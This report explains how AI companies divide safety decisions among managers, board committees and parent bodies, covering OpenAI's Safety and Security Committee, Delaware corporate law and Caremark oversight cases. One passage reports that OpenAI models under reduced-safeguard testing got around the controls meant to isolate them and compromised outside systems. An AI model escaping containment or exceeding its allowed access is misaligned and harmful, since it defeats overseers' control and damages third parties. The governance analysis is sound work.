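# Board Committees and Full-Board Authority over AI Safety Decisions

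## Boards, committees and managers: who decides what

On May 28, 2024, OpenAI's board of directors formed a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) responsible for "making recommendations to the full Board on critical safety and security decisions" across the company's projects and operations (OpenAI, 2024). The committee first had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes. It would then give its recommendations to the full board, and OpenAI would tell the public which ones it had adopted. Four directors led the committee, including chief executive Sam Altman. Five senior employees also served on it, including the chief scientist and the head of security.

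A committee with that brief can ask questions and give advice, but the brief alone does not let it stop a model. AI companies must repeatedly decide whether a new model is safe enough to train further, use in-house or sell, and they have divided that decision differently among managers, board committees, full boards and sometimes a separate parent organization. A safety committee's influence depends largely on its place in that division and on what happens when it disagrees with the people who want to go ahead.

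### Who is who in a company

A company's directors, acting together as its board, hold final legal authority over its business. A single director has a vote but, in most matters, no power to give orders. Officers, such as the chief executive and the chief financial officer, are the senior employees who run the company day to day. Together they are called management. One person can be both a director and an officer, as Altman is at OpenAI. But most directors of large American companies have other jobs and depend on management for much of what they know about the company.

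The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, publishes principles of corporate governance that serve as an international benchmark. Under the 2023 version, the board guides strategy, decides how much risk the company should accept, and appoints the chief executive and replaces them when necessary. Boards leave nearly all operating decisions to officers but can fire an officer who defies them on something they care about. Directors also owe the company a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty.

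A board committee is a group of directors to whom the full board assigns a subject. *The role of board-level committees in corporate governance* (Rey, 2022) traces the practice to the 1940s, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission recommended that companies have outside directors oversee their audits. By 2021, 90% of the 50 jurisdictions in an OECD survey required an independent audit committee. Much of boards' work has moved into committees. Rey cites a study by Adams in which committee work grew from about 40% of outside directors' activity in 1996 to about 60% in 2010.

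Boards delegate to committees mostly for practical reasons. A few directors can meet more often than the whole board and can build up knowledge of a technical subject. A committee of outside directors can also counterbalance a powerful chief executive. These reasons all apply to AI safety, where perhaps one or two directors in ten could read a set of test results critically. Rey also lists drawbacks, which are that committees can become silos, their members may hold back information, and having too many of them can make the board as a whole less accountable. For example, a director who is not on the safety committee may well assume that someone else is reading the test results.

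The OECD's position is that committees monitor and advise, while all the directors together are responsible for decisions, "unless legally defined otherwise". This exception allows committees to have powers of their own, to the extent that company statutes permit.

Despite its name, an AI ethics board is usually made up of employees or invited outsiders rather than directors, and its members have no share in the legal authority of the board of directors. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) discusses how companies might set up such bodies, and several of its points about votes and binding decisions also apply to committees of directors.

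A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. A nonprofit parent is an organization that has no shareholders, exists for a charitable purpose and controls a business. OpenAI has both. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it began as a nonprofit in 2015, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and reorganized in October 2025. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The Foundation held 26% of the Group's shares after the reorganization, but special voting rights let it appoint all of the Group's directors and replace them at any time. Because the Foundation and the Group each have a board, "the full board" at OpenAI could mean either one. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board.

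### The decisions that carry risk

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes the steps for releasing a frontier model, which is one of the most capable models of its time. Before deployment, staff run proxy tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They sort the results into tiers according to what the model could help someone do, or could do by itself. They then add safeguards to match, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and record their reasoning, including the conditions under which it might no longer hold. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not release the model without further safeguards.

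This takes a lot of judgment, partly because the tests measure proxies. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people may later find better ways to draw them out, and calls the final decision a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. Two competent people can see the same results and disagree about whether the testing was good enough. The stakes of that disagreement have risen. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating that calls for stronger safeguards.

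By default, managers make the decisions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for testing models and choosing safeguards, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them. The SSC oversees those decisions. The details may have changed since then. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way.

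Release is also only one of the points where things can go wrong. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections for each. The breach in Constantin's title happened before any release. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company's models were undergoing internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards when they got around the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models.

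Whether to continue training a model is also a safety decision. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a group that evaluates AI models, finds that companies' frameworks typically provide for tests during training as well as before and after deployment, and for halting development in some circumstances. Security also requires decisions, above all about protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A committee with authority only over releases gets involved after many of these decisions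 have been made.

### Five ways to divide the decision

Suppose a company has nine directors, including the chief executive, and three of the others form a safety committee. Management plans to release a new model on Friday. On Tuesday the committee reads the safety report and decides that one test is inadequate. The test was meant to show whether the model could break into corporate networks, but the testers gave it only a few attempts and no outside tools, so the model's poor score proves little. The committee wants two more weeks. The chief executive thinks the test is fine and knows that a competitor is about to launch. Unless a rule provides otherwise, management may release the model without asking anyone.

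The table ranks five arrangements by how hard it is for management to get around whoever holds the power.

| Arrangement | Who can stop the Friday release? | Who can overrule whom? | What if nobody acts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to the board | The chief executive or the full board | Both can disregard the committee | The model goes out |
| Right to information and review | The chief executive or the full board | Both can disregard the committee, once it has seen the evidence | The model goes out, unless the rules make release wait for the review |
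| Delegated authority | The committee, as well as the chief executive and the full board | The full board can reverse the committee; the chief executive cannot | It depends on whether the committee has a power to block or a power to approve |
| Approval right held by a separate body | The separate body, by withholding consent | Nobody inside the company can overrule the separate body | The model stays in |
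| Direct control through appointment and removal | Whoever controls the board, by replacing directors or threatening to | Nobody inside the company can overrule the controller | The model goes out |

If the committee can only advise, the release can go ahead even after its members vote three to nothing for a delay. Their vote is a recommendation to the full board, which may not meet until next month. The members can press for an emergency meeting, but they would then need two more votes by Friday to reach a five-vote majority. Schuett and colleagues warn that an ethics board will be of little use in an emergency if it cannot meet at short notice, or can do so only when the company asks.

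Advisers do have some leverage outside the rules, because they can go public or resign. When Axon, the company behind the Taser, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, nine of the eleven members quit. The resignations drew attention to the dispute but effectively ended the ethics board, so a committee can use mass resignation only once.

Without a right to information, the committee in the example might never have learned how thin the test was. The OECD notes that outside directors do not typically have the same access to information as key managers, and suggests giving them access to people such as the chief risk officer and to independent advice at the company's expense. With such a right, the committee could demand the full results and question the testers without the chief executive in the room, though this would not by itself change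 the release date. Much depends on how the right is worded. If management only has to brief the committee before release, a briefing on Thursday night is enough, but if release has to wait until the committee finishes its review, a slow review delays it. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI promised its own committee briefings on the safety evaluations for major releases, along with regular reports.

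Delegated authority shifts the burden of finding votes. Suppose the full board has passed a resolution letting the committee delay any release until it is satisfied. On Wednesday the committee votes two to one to hold the model. The Friday release is off, and the chief executive has to win over the committee or go to the full board, which can normally reverse the decision or take the power back. Now it is the people who want to release who need five votes, and they have to find them among the seven directors who did not vote for delay. (The SSC moved in this direction in September 2024, when OpenAI gave it authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release.)

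When a safety committee fails to act, the result can favor caution or speed, depending on the default. Suppose two of the three committee members are traveling and the committee lacks a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote. The model is released if the committee's power is to block releases, but held back if releases need its approval. Schuett and colleagues point out that strict quorum and majority rules can bias a body toward this kind of inaction.

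An approval right takes the final decision away from the company's own board. Suppose the company's charter forbids any release without the consent of its nonprofit parent. If the committee takes its concern about the test to the parent and the parent withholds consent, the nine directors cannot lawfully release the model, even by a unanimous vote. They would have to change the charter, which takes time and may also need the parent's agreement.

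The weak point is enforcement. Schuett and colleagues observe that if a company ignores an outside ethics board whose powers are binding under a contract, the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract. That would do little good if millions of people were already using the model. OpenAI's arrangements seem to include broadly similar powers. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group critical of the company's restructuring, reads the corporate filings as giving the Foundation approval rights over safety and security decisions, including the power to halt a release. A power to halt is somewhat weaker than a requirement of consent, because the holder must notice the problem and act in time.

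Direct control gives a parent the most power but is the least suited to urgent decisions. A parent that can remove the directors can eventually get any decision it wants, since the new directors can dismiss the chief executive. But it has to appoint them first and they have to meet, and by then the model may have been out for days. The power has most of its effect in advance, because a chief executive who expects the parent to object will probably call before setting a release date. It is also more effective when nobody else has it. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported Delaware's attorney general as announcing that the nonprofit has the sole power to appoint and remove the directors of the business. Not For Private Gain agrees about appointment but finds that the right to remove is not exclusive. If so, someone who wanted a release could still remove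 directors who sided with the nonprofit on delaying it.

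## What a board can hand over to a committee by law

Corporate law partly determines whether a safety committee's vote can hold up a release. OpenAI, Anthropic and many other large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law applies to them. The main rules, in section 141 of the state's *General Corporation Law*, let a board hand almost any operating decision to a committee and take it back about as easily.

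### What section 141 allows

Section 141(a) gives authority to the full board by providing that a company's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors" unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. (The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is the founding document a company files with the state.) The words "under the direction of" allow managers to run things day to day. Under the exception for charters, a charter can move some of the board's powers to other people to exercise in its place.

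Section 141(c) lets the board set up committees of one or more directors. A committee can exercise "all the powers and authority of the board" in running the business, but only as far as a board resolution (a recorded decision of the board) or the bylaws (the company's standing internal rules) provide. An outsider can therefore learn very little about a committee's powers from its name. A committee is advisory if the board's resolution gives it power only to make recommendations. But if the board resolves that management may not release a frontier model without the committee's approval, the members hold part of the board's own power, and a chief executive who releases one anyway is disobeying the board.

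A board cannot delegate two kinds of decision to a committee. A committee cannot approve or recommend anything the statute requires stockholders to vote on, such as most mergers, other than the election or removal of directors. It also cannot change the bylaws. (Companies incorporated before July 1996 have a slightly longer list of exclusions, unless their boards opt out of it.) Training a model, using it in-house and releasing it fall into neither category. So a board can give its safety committee full power to stop any of these, but the committee cannot protect that power by writing it into the bylaws.

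When a controlling stockholder does a deal with the company, section 144 of Delaware's corporation law protects the people involved from certain lawsuits if a committee of at least two disinterested directors approves or recommends the deal. The protection applies only if the board has expressly given the committee authority to reject the deal; power to advise against it is not enough. Boards don't have to follow this model for AI safety, but a board that wants its safety committee to have a veto could expressly grant it the same authority to reject.

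The default voting rules can let a few directors decide for the whole group. In a committee of three, two members make a quorum, and if only two attend, both must agree. The company can lower the quorum to a third, which would let one member decide alone. Members may take part by telephone, so the committee can still have a quorum when two directors are traveling. A written decision without a meeting requires the consent of every member. On a board of nine, five directors make a quorum, and three of those five can carry a vote. A chief executive who wants to reverse the committee may therefore need only three votes on a day when four directors are away. The charter or bylaws can require a larger majority.

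A board that created a committee by resolution can normally use another resolution to narrow its powers, replace its members or dissolve it. Section 141(c) does not require a waiting period or reasons. In the Friday release example, the full board could meet on Thursday, abolish the safety committee and release the model on schedule. The directors would still owe the company their fiduciary duties in doing so, and the minutes might look very bad in a later lawsuit.

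Many other states base their statutes on the Model Business Corporation Act, which a committee of the American Bar Association drafts. Its section 8.25 is broadly similar to section 141. Only directors can sit on a committee that exercises the board's powers, and the committee cannot change the bylaws or take over decisions that belong to the stockholders. The Model Act is stricter in a few places. Setting up a committee and choosing its members takes a majority of all the directors in office, so on a nine-member board five must vote in favor, even if only five attend. A committee also cannot fill vacancies on the board, or approve dividends except within limits the board has set. Under section 8.25, creating a committee does not by itself satisfy the other directors' duty of care, while section 141 leaves that question to the courts.

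### Outsiders, experts and the directors who rely on them

The SSC originally included senior employees as well as directors, so it could not have exercised the board's power under section 141(c), which requires a committee to consist of directors. Its directors could have exercised that power on their own, with the employees advising them, if the board had delegated it to them. The mixed membership caused no legal difficulty because the group's job was only to advise, but it would have mattered if someone had later claimed that the whole group had voted to block a model.

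A board can still give power to people who are not directors by treating them as part of management. Companies may appoint officers and agents, so the board could require sign-off from the head of safety, or from a panel of employees and outside scientists, before any model ships. The arrangement runs into legal trouble if the directors promise to accept whatever those people decide. J. Travis Laster (2024), a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, the state's trial court for disputes within companies, reviewed decades of these cases in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*. In one from 1969, a board let its president and secretary decide whether to sell all the company's assets, and on what terms, as long as they got more than a minimum price. The court held this invalid because the officers might not decide as the board would have.

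By contrast, courts have accepted arrangements in which the board kept the final decision. One board asked a financial adviser to recommend the terms of a share exchange but made the decision itself. Another hired a firm to manage the company's investments and could cancel the contract at any time. An outside safety panel is therefore legally secure as long as the board can overrule or dismiss it, but those powers also make the panel weak in a dispute over a release.

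Directors outside a committee do not have to repeat its work. Section 141(e) protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from officers, employees or board committees. It also protects reliance on outside experts, if the company chose them with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the matter is within their competence. The other six directors could therefore accept the safety committee's report on a model without rerunning the tests. But a director who knew how limited the disputed test was would have trouble claiming to have relied on its result in good faith. Directors who delegate keep their duty to oversee serious risks, which Delaware lawyers call the Caremark duty.

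The rules are looser for a nonstock corporation, which has no shares and is the usual form for a Delaware nonprofit. Section 141 applies to it by default, but section 141(j) lets its charter set up a different kind of management. A nonprofit's charter could give the final say over safety to a panel that includes outsiders. The SSC is a committee of the nonprofit parent's board, so the parent's charter could change almost any rule about what the committee may lawfully do.

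That freedom does not extend to private agreements among the people in charge. Laster recounts the case of the Benwood Foundation, a nonstock corporation whose four trustees had agreed in advance who would succeed each of them and that the board would stay at four members, although the charter allowed three to five. The court held in 1979 that the trustees could not bind themselves in this way. Stockholders can bargain away the rights that come with their shares, but the trustees had no ownership stake, only duties, and they needed to be free to use their judgment when a vacancy arose.

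### Resolution, bylaw, charter or contract

A company can write a veto for its safety committee in any of four places. The wording could be the same in all four, but who can remove it depends on where it is written.

| Where the veto is written | Who can change it | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The full board, by an ordinary vote | The directors repeal it when it becomes inconvenient |
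| Bylaw | The stockholders, and usually the board as well | The board repeals it, or a court finds that it ties the board's hands too tightly |
| Charter clause | The board and the stockholders together | Whoever controls enough votes amends it |
| Contract | The company and the other party together | The other party waives it, or the company breaks it and pays |

A committee's veto is often only slightly more permanent in the bylaws than in a board resolution. Stockholders can always amend the bylaws, and most charters let the board amend them too. A board with that power can remove the veto in a single meeting, just as it could repeal a resolution. If the charter withholds that power from the board, a bylaw protects the committee's veto from the other directors.

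Delaware law also limits how far a bylaw can restrict the full board. In 2008, the Delaware Supreme Court struck down a proposed bylaw that would have made a company reimburse stockholders who ran their own candidates for director, because it would have forced the directors to pay even when their fiduciary duties required them to refuse. A bylaw can give a committee of directors the power to block a release. A bylaw that also barred the full board from ever reversing the committee would be easier to challenge, since section 141(a) calls for limits on the board to appear in the charter.

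Amending a charter normally takes a board resolution followed by a majority vote of the shares, so a board acting alone cannot remove a veto written into the charter. In a nonstock corporation, the governing body can usually amend the charter alone, so a nonprofit that wants a lasting commitment has to write a requirement for some further consent into its charter. Unlike a board resolution, a charter can also give part of the board's power to someone who is not on the board. Laster cites a 1966 ruling that upheld a charter provision allowing a company's general counsel to break deadlocks among the directors.

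An existing company may be able to get this result with a "golden share", a single share of preferred stock with special voting rights. Some charters already authorize the board to issue preferred stock on whatever terms it chooses, and those terms then become part of the charter. A board with that authority could issue one share with a right to vote on frontier releases to an outside safety committee, without the other stockholders' approval. But a charter cannot override the mandatory parts of the statute, for example by giving directors permanent tenure.

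The four documents also differ in what happens when a company ignores them. If a charter clause denies the company the power to release a model without consent, section 124 lets a stockholder ask a court to block the release and the company sue the directors or officers responsible for its losses. The attorney general can also seek an order against unauthorized business. Richards, Layton & Finger (2024), a Delaware law firm, points out that a stockholder's contractual right can lead to a remedy for breach but cannot carry out a corporate action by itself, as a charter provision can. A charter could thus empower a safety committee to withdraw a released model on its own authority, whereas a committee with the same right under a contract would have to get the company to act or go to court.

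### The Moelis case and the 2024 amendment

Contracts became the most disputed of the four because founders had found them so useful. Ken Moelis founded an investment bank and took it public in 2014. The day before its shares began trading, the company signed a contract that required his written consent for eighteen categories of action, including large debts, dividends, the annual budget and the hiring or removal of senior officers. The company also agreed to try to give his chosen directors a majority on the board, and to put a proportionate number of them on every committee. Moelis held 96.8% of the votes after the share sale and 40.4% by the time of the court's decision, but the contract still gave him the same control.

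A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023, arguing that the contract violated section 141(a). The company replied that every contract limits a board in some way. An exclusive supply deal prevents a company from buying from anyone else, and a lender may forbid it to pay dividends, yet nobody thinks these deals are illegal. The company argued that if courts could not distinguish a supply deal from the founder's agreement, they would have to uphold both.

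Laster rejected this in February 2024 and set out a two-step test. A court first asks whether the contract is an ordinary commercial deal or an internal governance arrangement. Section 141(a) does not apply to commercial deals. For a governance arrangement, the court then asks whether it deprives directors "in a very substantial way" of their duty to use their own judgment on management matters. That phrase comes from *Abercrombie v. Davies*, a 1956 case about stockholders who arranged for their directors to vote as a bloc. The eighteen consent rights failed the second step because together they covered nearly everything the board might do.

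Laster rejected the company's further argument that a veto leaves the directors free to decide because it only stops them from acting. In his view, directors who need someone's permission for every important step are in the position of managers proposing options to a board. He also struck down the provision on committees because section 141(c) gives the board the power to choose their members. He did not decide whether a shorter list of consent rights would have been lawful, but he noted that the founder could have had most of what he wanted by putting it in the charter.

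Delaware's legislature responded within months with an amendment, effective August 1, 2024, that added section 122(18) to the state's *General Corporation Law*. Despite section 141(a), a company may now agree by contract with current or prospective stockholders to get the consent of "1 or more persons or bodies" before taking specified actions. The board must set the minimum that the company receives in return, which can simply be the stockholder's promise to do or not do something. The contract cannot contradict the charter or include anything that would be illegal in a charter.

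According to the official summary of the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 313* (2024), the new contracting power covers only contracts with stockholders. It does not authorize contracts that bind directors personally or punish them for how they vote. Directors keep their fiduciary duties when they decide whether to sign a stockholder contract and whether to perform or break it. The older rules against handing too much authority to officers and agents remain, and a company can opt out of the new power in its charter.

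The amendment did not apply to lawsuits already pending, so the original dispute continued under the old law. On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision under laches, a doctrine that lets a court refuse to hear a claim brought too late. The pension fund had sued nine years after the parties signed the contract. The justices did not decide whether the consent rights violated section 141(a).

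To apply laches, the Supreme Court had to find that the contract was not void, because laches cannot save an act that never had any legal effect. It can save a voidable act, which counts as valid until a court sets it aside. Laster (2026), in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, explains the Supreme Court's new test for distinguishing the two, under which a court asks whether the company could have reached the same result by any lawful route. The founder's rights could have gone into the charter, so the contract was voidable at worst. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026), a law firm's commentary, predicts that the ruling will make it harder in practice for stockholders to challenge the validity of such contracts.

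The Delaware Supreme Court applied the ruling in May 2026 in *BRP Group, Inc. v. Wagner*. The plaintiff had sued more than three years after the company signed a similar contract, and she conceded that her challenge to its wording was now too late. She tried to continue with an "as-applied" challenge, which concerns how someone used a right on a particular occasion. The court rejected it because she had not alleged that anyone had ever used the consent rights. This suggests that a new dispute could begin when someone uses them.

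### An approval right for an outside committee

Suppose an AI company signs a contract with an independent committee of scientists, promising not to release a frontier model without their consent. The scientists own no shares, so section 122(18) does not protect the contract. The company can rely on its general power to make contracts, but a court would probably still apply the older case law, because a standing right to approve a company's main products looks much more like internal governance than a supply deal.

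The second step of the test is harder to predict. The promise covers only one kind of decision, unlike the eighteen consent rights in *Moelis*, which helps the company. But Delaware courts have struck down narrow restrictions before, including the Benwood trustees' agreement about vacancies. The outcome would depend on whether releasing a model is central enough to managing the company, and it may well be for a company that does little except build and sell models.

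The company could reduce the risk by making the promise to somebody with a commercial stake. If an insurer or a large customer insisted on independent approval before each release, the promise would resemble the conditions that lenders routinely impose. Laster found no case in which a Delaware court had used section 141(a) to strike down a term in a commercial agreement. The insurer could, however, agree to drop the condition, perhaps in return for a higher premium.

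Section 122(18) offers a more direct route if a stockholder signs the contract. It seems the contract can require consent from someone other than that stockholder, so an investor could bargain for a clause that requires the scientists' approval. A parent organization that owns shares can also bargain for its own approval right, as the OpenAI Foundation can with OpenAI Group. But if the scientists are not parties to the contract, they may have no standing to enforce it, and the investor and the company could amend it without them. Giving the committee a share and making it a party would help with both problems.

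A company's lawyers will probably ask for an escape clause. In the *Goosehead* case, the founders of an insurance business had consent rights over major decisions, and the settlement let the board act without their consent if it reasonably determined that its fiduciary duties required this. The board would normally have to give the founders notice and a hearing first. BRP's version let the company act without consent if its independent directors unanimously decided in good faith that doing so was in the interest of the company and its stockholders. Either kind of clause could undo most of a safety committee's approval right, because directors who believe the company will lose its lead over a competitor if it delays may sincerely conclude that their duties require a release.

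Remedies are another difficulty. Schuett and colleagues' worry about breach of contract is more serious when the other party is a safety committee, because the committee loses no money if a model is released too early, so a court might award it almost nothing in damages. The committee needs a court order before the release, so the contract should give it advance notice of every release date and an express right to seek an injunction. Even then, a judge could refuse the order if enforcing the contract would cause the directors to breach their fiduciary duties.

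## Directors' legal duty to oversee safety

Under the Caremark duty, named after a 1996 case, directors remain responsible for overseeing serious risks even when they delegate. This duty is one of the few grounds on which a court could make an AI company's directors pay personally for a safety disaster, so it influences how boards set up safety committees and what those committees write down.

Oversight claims usually reach court as derivative suits, in which a stockholder sues the directors on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. The board normally decides whether to sue, so the stockholder must give specific reasons to doubt that a majority of the directors could decide fairly, for example because they would probably be liable themselves. Most oversight cases end at this stage. A stockholder who gets past it has shown only that the allegations, if true, could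 amount to a breach.

### Two ways to breach the duty

Caremark International was a health-care company that paid about $250 million after government investigations into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Stockholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. In the settlement, the directors paid nothing, but the company agreed to set up a compliance and ethics committee of four directors. Chancellor William Allen approved the settlement because the claims were so weak. But he also wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure important information reaches them. Many lawyers had previously thought that a board could wait to do this until something made it suspicious.

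The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's standard in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) recounts that a bank in that case had paid $50 million in fines because its employees failed to comply with a law against money laundering. The stockholders lost their suit against the directors because the board had put real resources into a compliance program and received regular reports on it. *Stone* also made oversight part of the duty of loyalty. Most Delaware companies' charters excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but a charter cannot excuse disloyalty or bad faith.

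Stockholders can prove a breach of the duty of oversight in two ways. They can show that the directors made no effort to set up any system for reporting or controlling a risk, or that the directors had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, typically by disregarding red flags. Either way, they have to show bad faith, which means that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

A breach of the oversight duty is hard to prove. Even gross negligence is not enough, and a board that built a clumsy system or misread a report has still tried to oversee the company. Stockholders also have to make their case from documents, usually before they can question any witnesses. They have a right to inspect some company records, but a 2025 amendment narrowed that right mostly to formal material such as board and committee minutes and presentations. Courts have dismissed oversight claims against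 the directors of General Motors, whose defective cars killed customers, and of Citigroup, which lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages.

### What judges found in the minutes

Stockholders' first big success came in a case about an ice cream company, Blue Bell Creameries. Regulators had been finding problems at its plants since 2009, including condensation dripping into cartons. The company had five positive tests for listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in 2013 and ten more in 2014. Management knew about them, but the minutes of the 2014 board meetings do not mention listeria. In September 2014 the directors heard that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. Blue Bell recalled all its products in April 2015, during a listeria outbreak that killed three people.

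The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed in 2019. Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss food safety and no rule requiring management to give it safety reports. The directors pointed to government inspections, employee manuals and outside audits, but the court held that these showed only what management was doing. Management's briefings on "operational issues" were not enough either, since nearly every board hears about operations at nearly every meeting. The court considered food safety "mission critical" for a company with essentially one product, so the board needed its own system for monitoring it. A company that sells little besides AI models is in a similar position, at least where the law regulates their safety.

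A few months later, Slights (2019), in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, considered a board that had an oversight system. Clovis had no drugs on the market and depended on a lung cancer drug that it was racing to bring to market against a rival drug from AstraZeneca. The main measure of the drug's success was the share of patients whose tumors shrank. The stockholders read the trial's rules as counting a result only if a second scan confirmed it. Management publicly reported a share of around 60%, which included unconfirmed results, when the confirmed share was about 40%. The directors had seen slides that labeled some of the results as unconfirmed.

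Slights doubted that the stockholders could prove a no-system claim, because a committee was responsible for compliance with drug regulations and the full board reviewed the trial at every meeting. But he allowed the ignored-warning claim. Several directors were experts, including a Harvard medical professor who had led clinical trials, so he could infer that they understood the slides. He also refused, at that stage, to excuse the directors for relying on management. Expertise and detailed briefings are useful to an AI safety committee, but they also make it harder for its members to plead ignorance. Slights warned that the stockholders might struggle to prove that poor oversight had caused their loss, since the drug may simply not have worked.

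The 2021 Boeing ruling followed two crashes of the 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), the court let the claims proceed because none of the board's committees was in charge of airplane safety and the directors did not receive safety reports on a regular schedule. Judge Morgan Zurn also accepted that the first crash was a red flag the directors might have ignored, since they had treated it largely as a public relations problem. The case settled for $237.5 million, paid to Boeing, and reforms that included a board safety committee.

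Officers can breach the duty too. In January 2023, the judge J. Travis Laster let a claim proceed that the global head of human resources at McDonald's had ignored signs of sexual harassment. *Corporate Officers, Like Directors, Owe a Duty of Oversight* (Micheletti, 2023) describes this as the first ruling that officers owe a duty of oversight. An AI company's chief executive or head of safety could therefore face a claim over warnings that never reached the board.

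On March 1, Laster dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023). He also ended the rest of the case in a short order, because the board could decide for itself whether to sue the officer. Simpson Thacher (2023) questioned how much weight the January ruling would carry after that, but it seems to have held up so far. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) reports that in September 2025 the same court allowed oversight claims against both directors and officers of Teligent. Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) describes another ruling that boards and senior officers may be liable for ignoring clear signs of workplace sexual misconduct.

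### Whether a committee protects the public or the directors

In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door came off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 at about 15,000 feet. Stockholders sued again, but this time Zurn (2026) dismissed the case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, partly because airplane safety had come up at every board meeting and the new safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years.

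The stockholders had filled 95 pages with warnings taken from reports to the directors. Zurn found that many of these described general business risks or problems unrelated to the door panel. A more troubling warning was that Boeing employees had been wrongly certifying that they had completed required steps and inspections. According to a 2023 report, efforts to stop this had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Zurn held that management was working on the problem and that the reports did not show a need for the board to step in.

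The two Boeing rulings lend some support to the cynical view that safety committees protect directors more than the public. The case against the board without a safety committee ended in a large settlement. After Boeing created a committee, part of an airplane still fell off, but the directors won the second case. Courts ask whether directors tried to oversee the risk, and Strine expressly declined to examine how well an oversight system worked. He also observed that stockholders usually lose when the board has a relevant committee, regular reports or outside monitors. A commentary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance recommends clear committee mandates and records of follow-up partly because they help defend against oversight claims.

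Zurn replies that the stockholders' theory would turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". If every candid report could become a red flag in a later lawsuit, boards would have good reason to ask for fewer of them. As *Clovis* shows, directors who receive specific information about a violation can no longer claim they were not told.

The cynics seem to be right about claims that a board had no system for overseeing safety. A committee that meets regularly and keeps minutes will defeat nearly all of these claims, whether or not it makes anyone safer. It gives much less protection against claims that directors ignored warnings, because its minutes may contain the best evidence against its members. Two lawsuits also cannot show whether Boeing's committee made flying safer, because the judge was not deciding that question.

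### Risky choices that break no law

Under Delaware law, directors may not knowingly let the company break the law, but deciding how much business risk to accept is a central part of their job, and judges are reluctant to second-guess it. In 2022 a judge dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to break into its customers' networks. The committees responsible for cybersecurity had not reported to the full board on the subject for more than two years. The judge reasoned that, unless the law sets a requirement, how much effort to spend on stopping criminals is a business decision. He added that no Delaware case had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk, though he could imagine an extreme case that would.

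Zurn applied the same distinction to Boeing's production targets. The stockholders argued that the board had approved schedules too fast to meet safely, but they did not allege that the targets were illegal. Zurn treated the targets as business decisions and noted that Boeing had sometimes delayed production increases when problems arose. She contrasted Boeing with Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive had allegedly flouted mine safety laws to cut costs.

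A release date for an AI model is much like a production target. Suppose the nine-director company from the earlier example releases its model on Friday despite the inadequate hacking test, and criminals use the model to break into hospitals. The directors knew their safety committee wanted two more weeks. If no law required a better test, they would probably still win an oversight case, because they had heard the warning and made a lawful business decision. The families of patients who died might sue the company, but the Caremark duty would help them very little.

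*Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the 2026 ruling as taking a narrower view of which claims can survive than other recent cases did. If other judges follow it, the gap will matter more.

### Safety frameworks with legal force

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, narrows the gap by requiring the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI faces penalties if it breaks its own Frontier Governance Framework.

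The legal position on the Friday release now depends on the commitments in the company's framework. If the framework commits the company to giving the model outside tools and many attempts during hacking tests, releasing the model after a weaker test could violate state law. Directors who knew this and did nothing would find it much harder to defend their inaction as a business decision. No Delaware court has ruled on the point, but the argument follows fairly directly from *Clovis*, where the alleged violation also concerned a testing protocol the company had chosen for itself.

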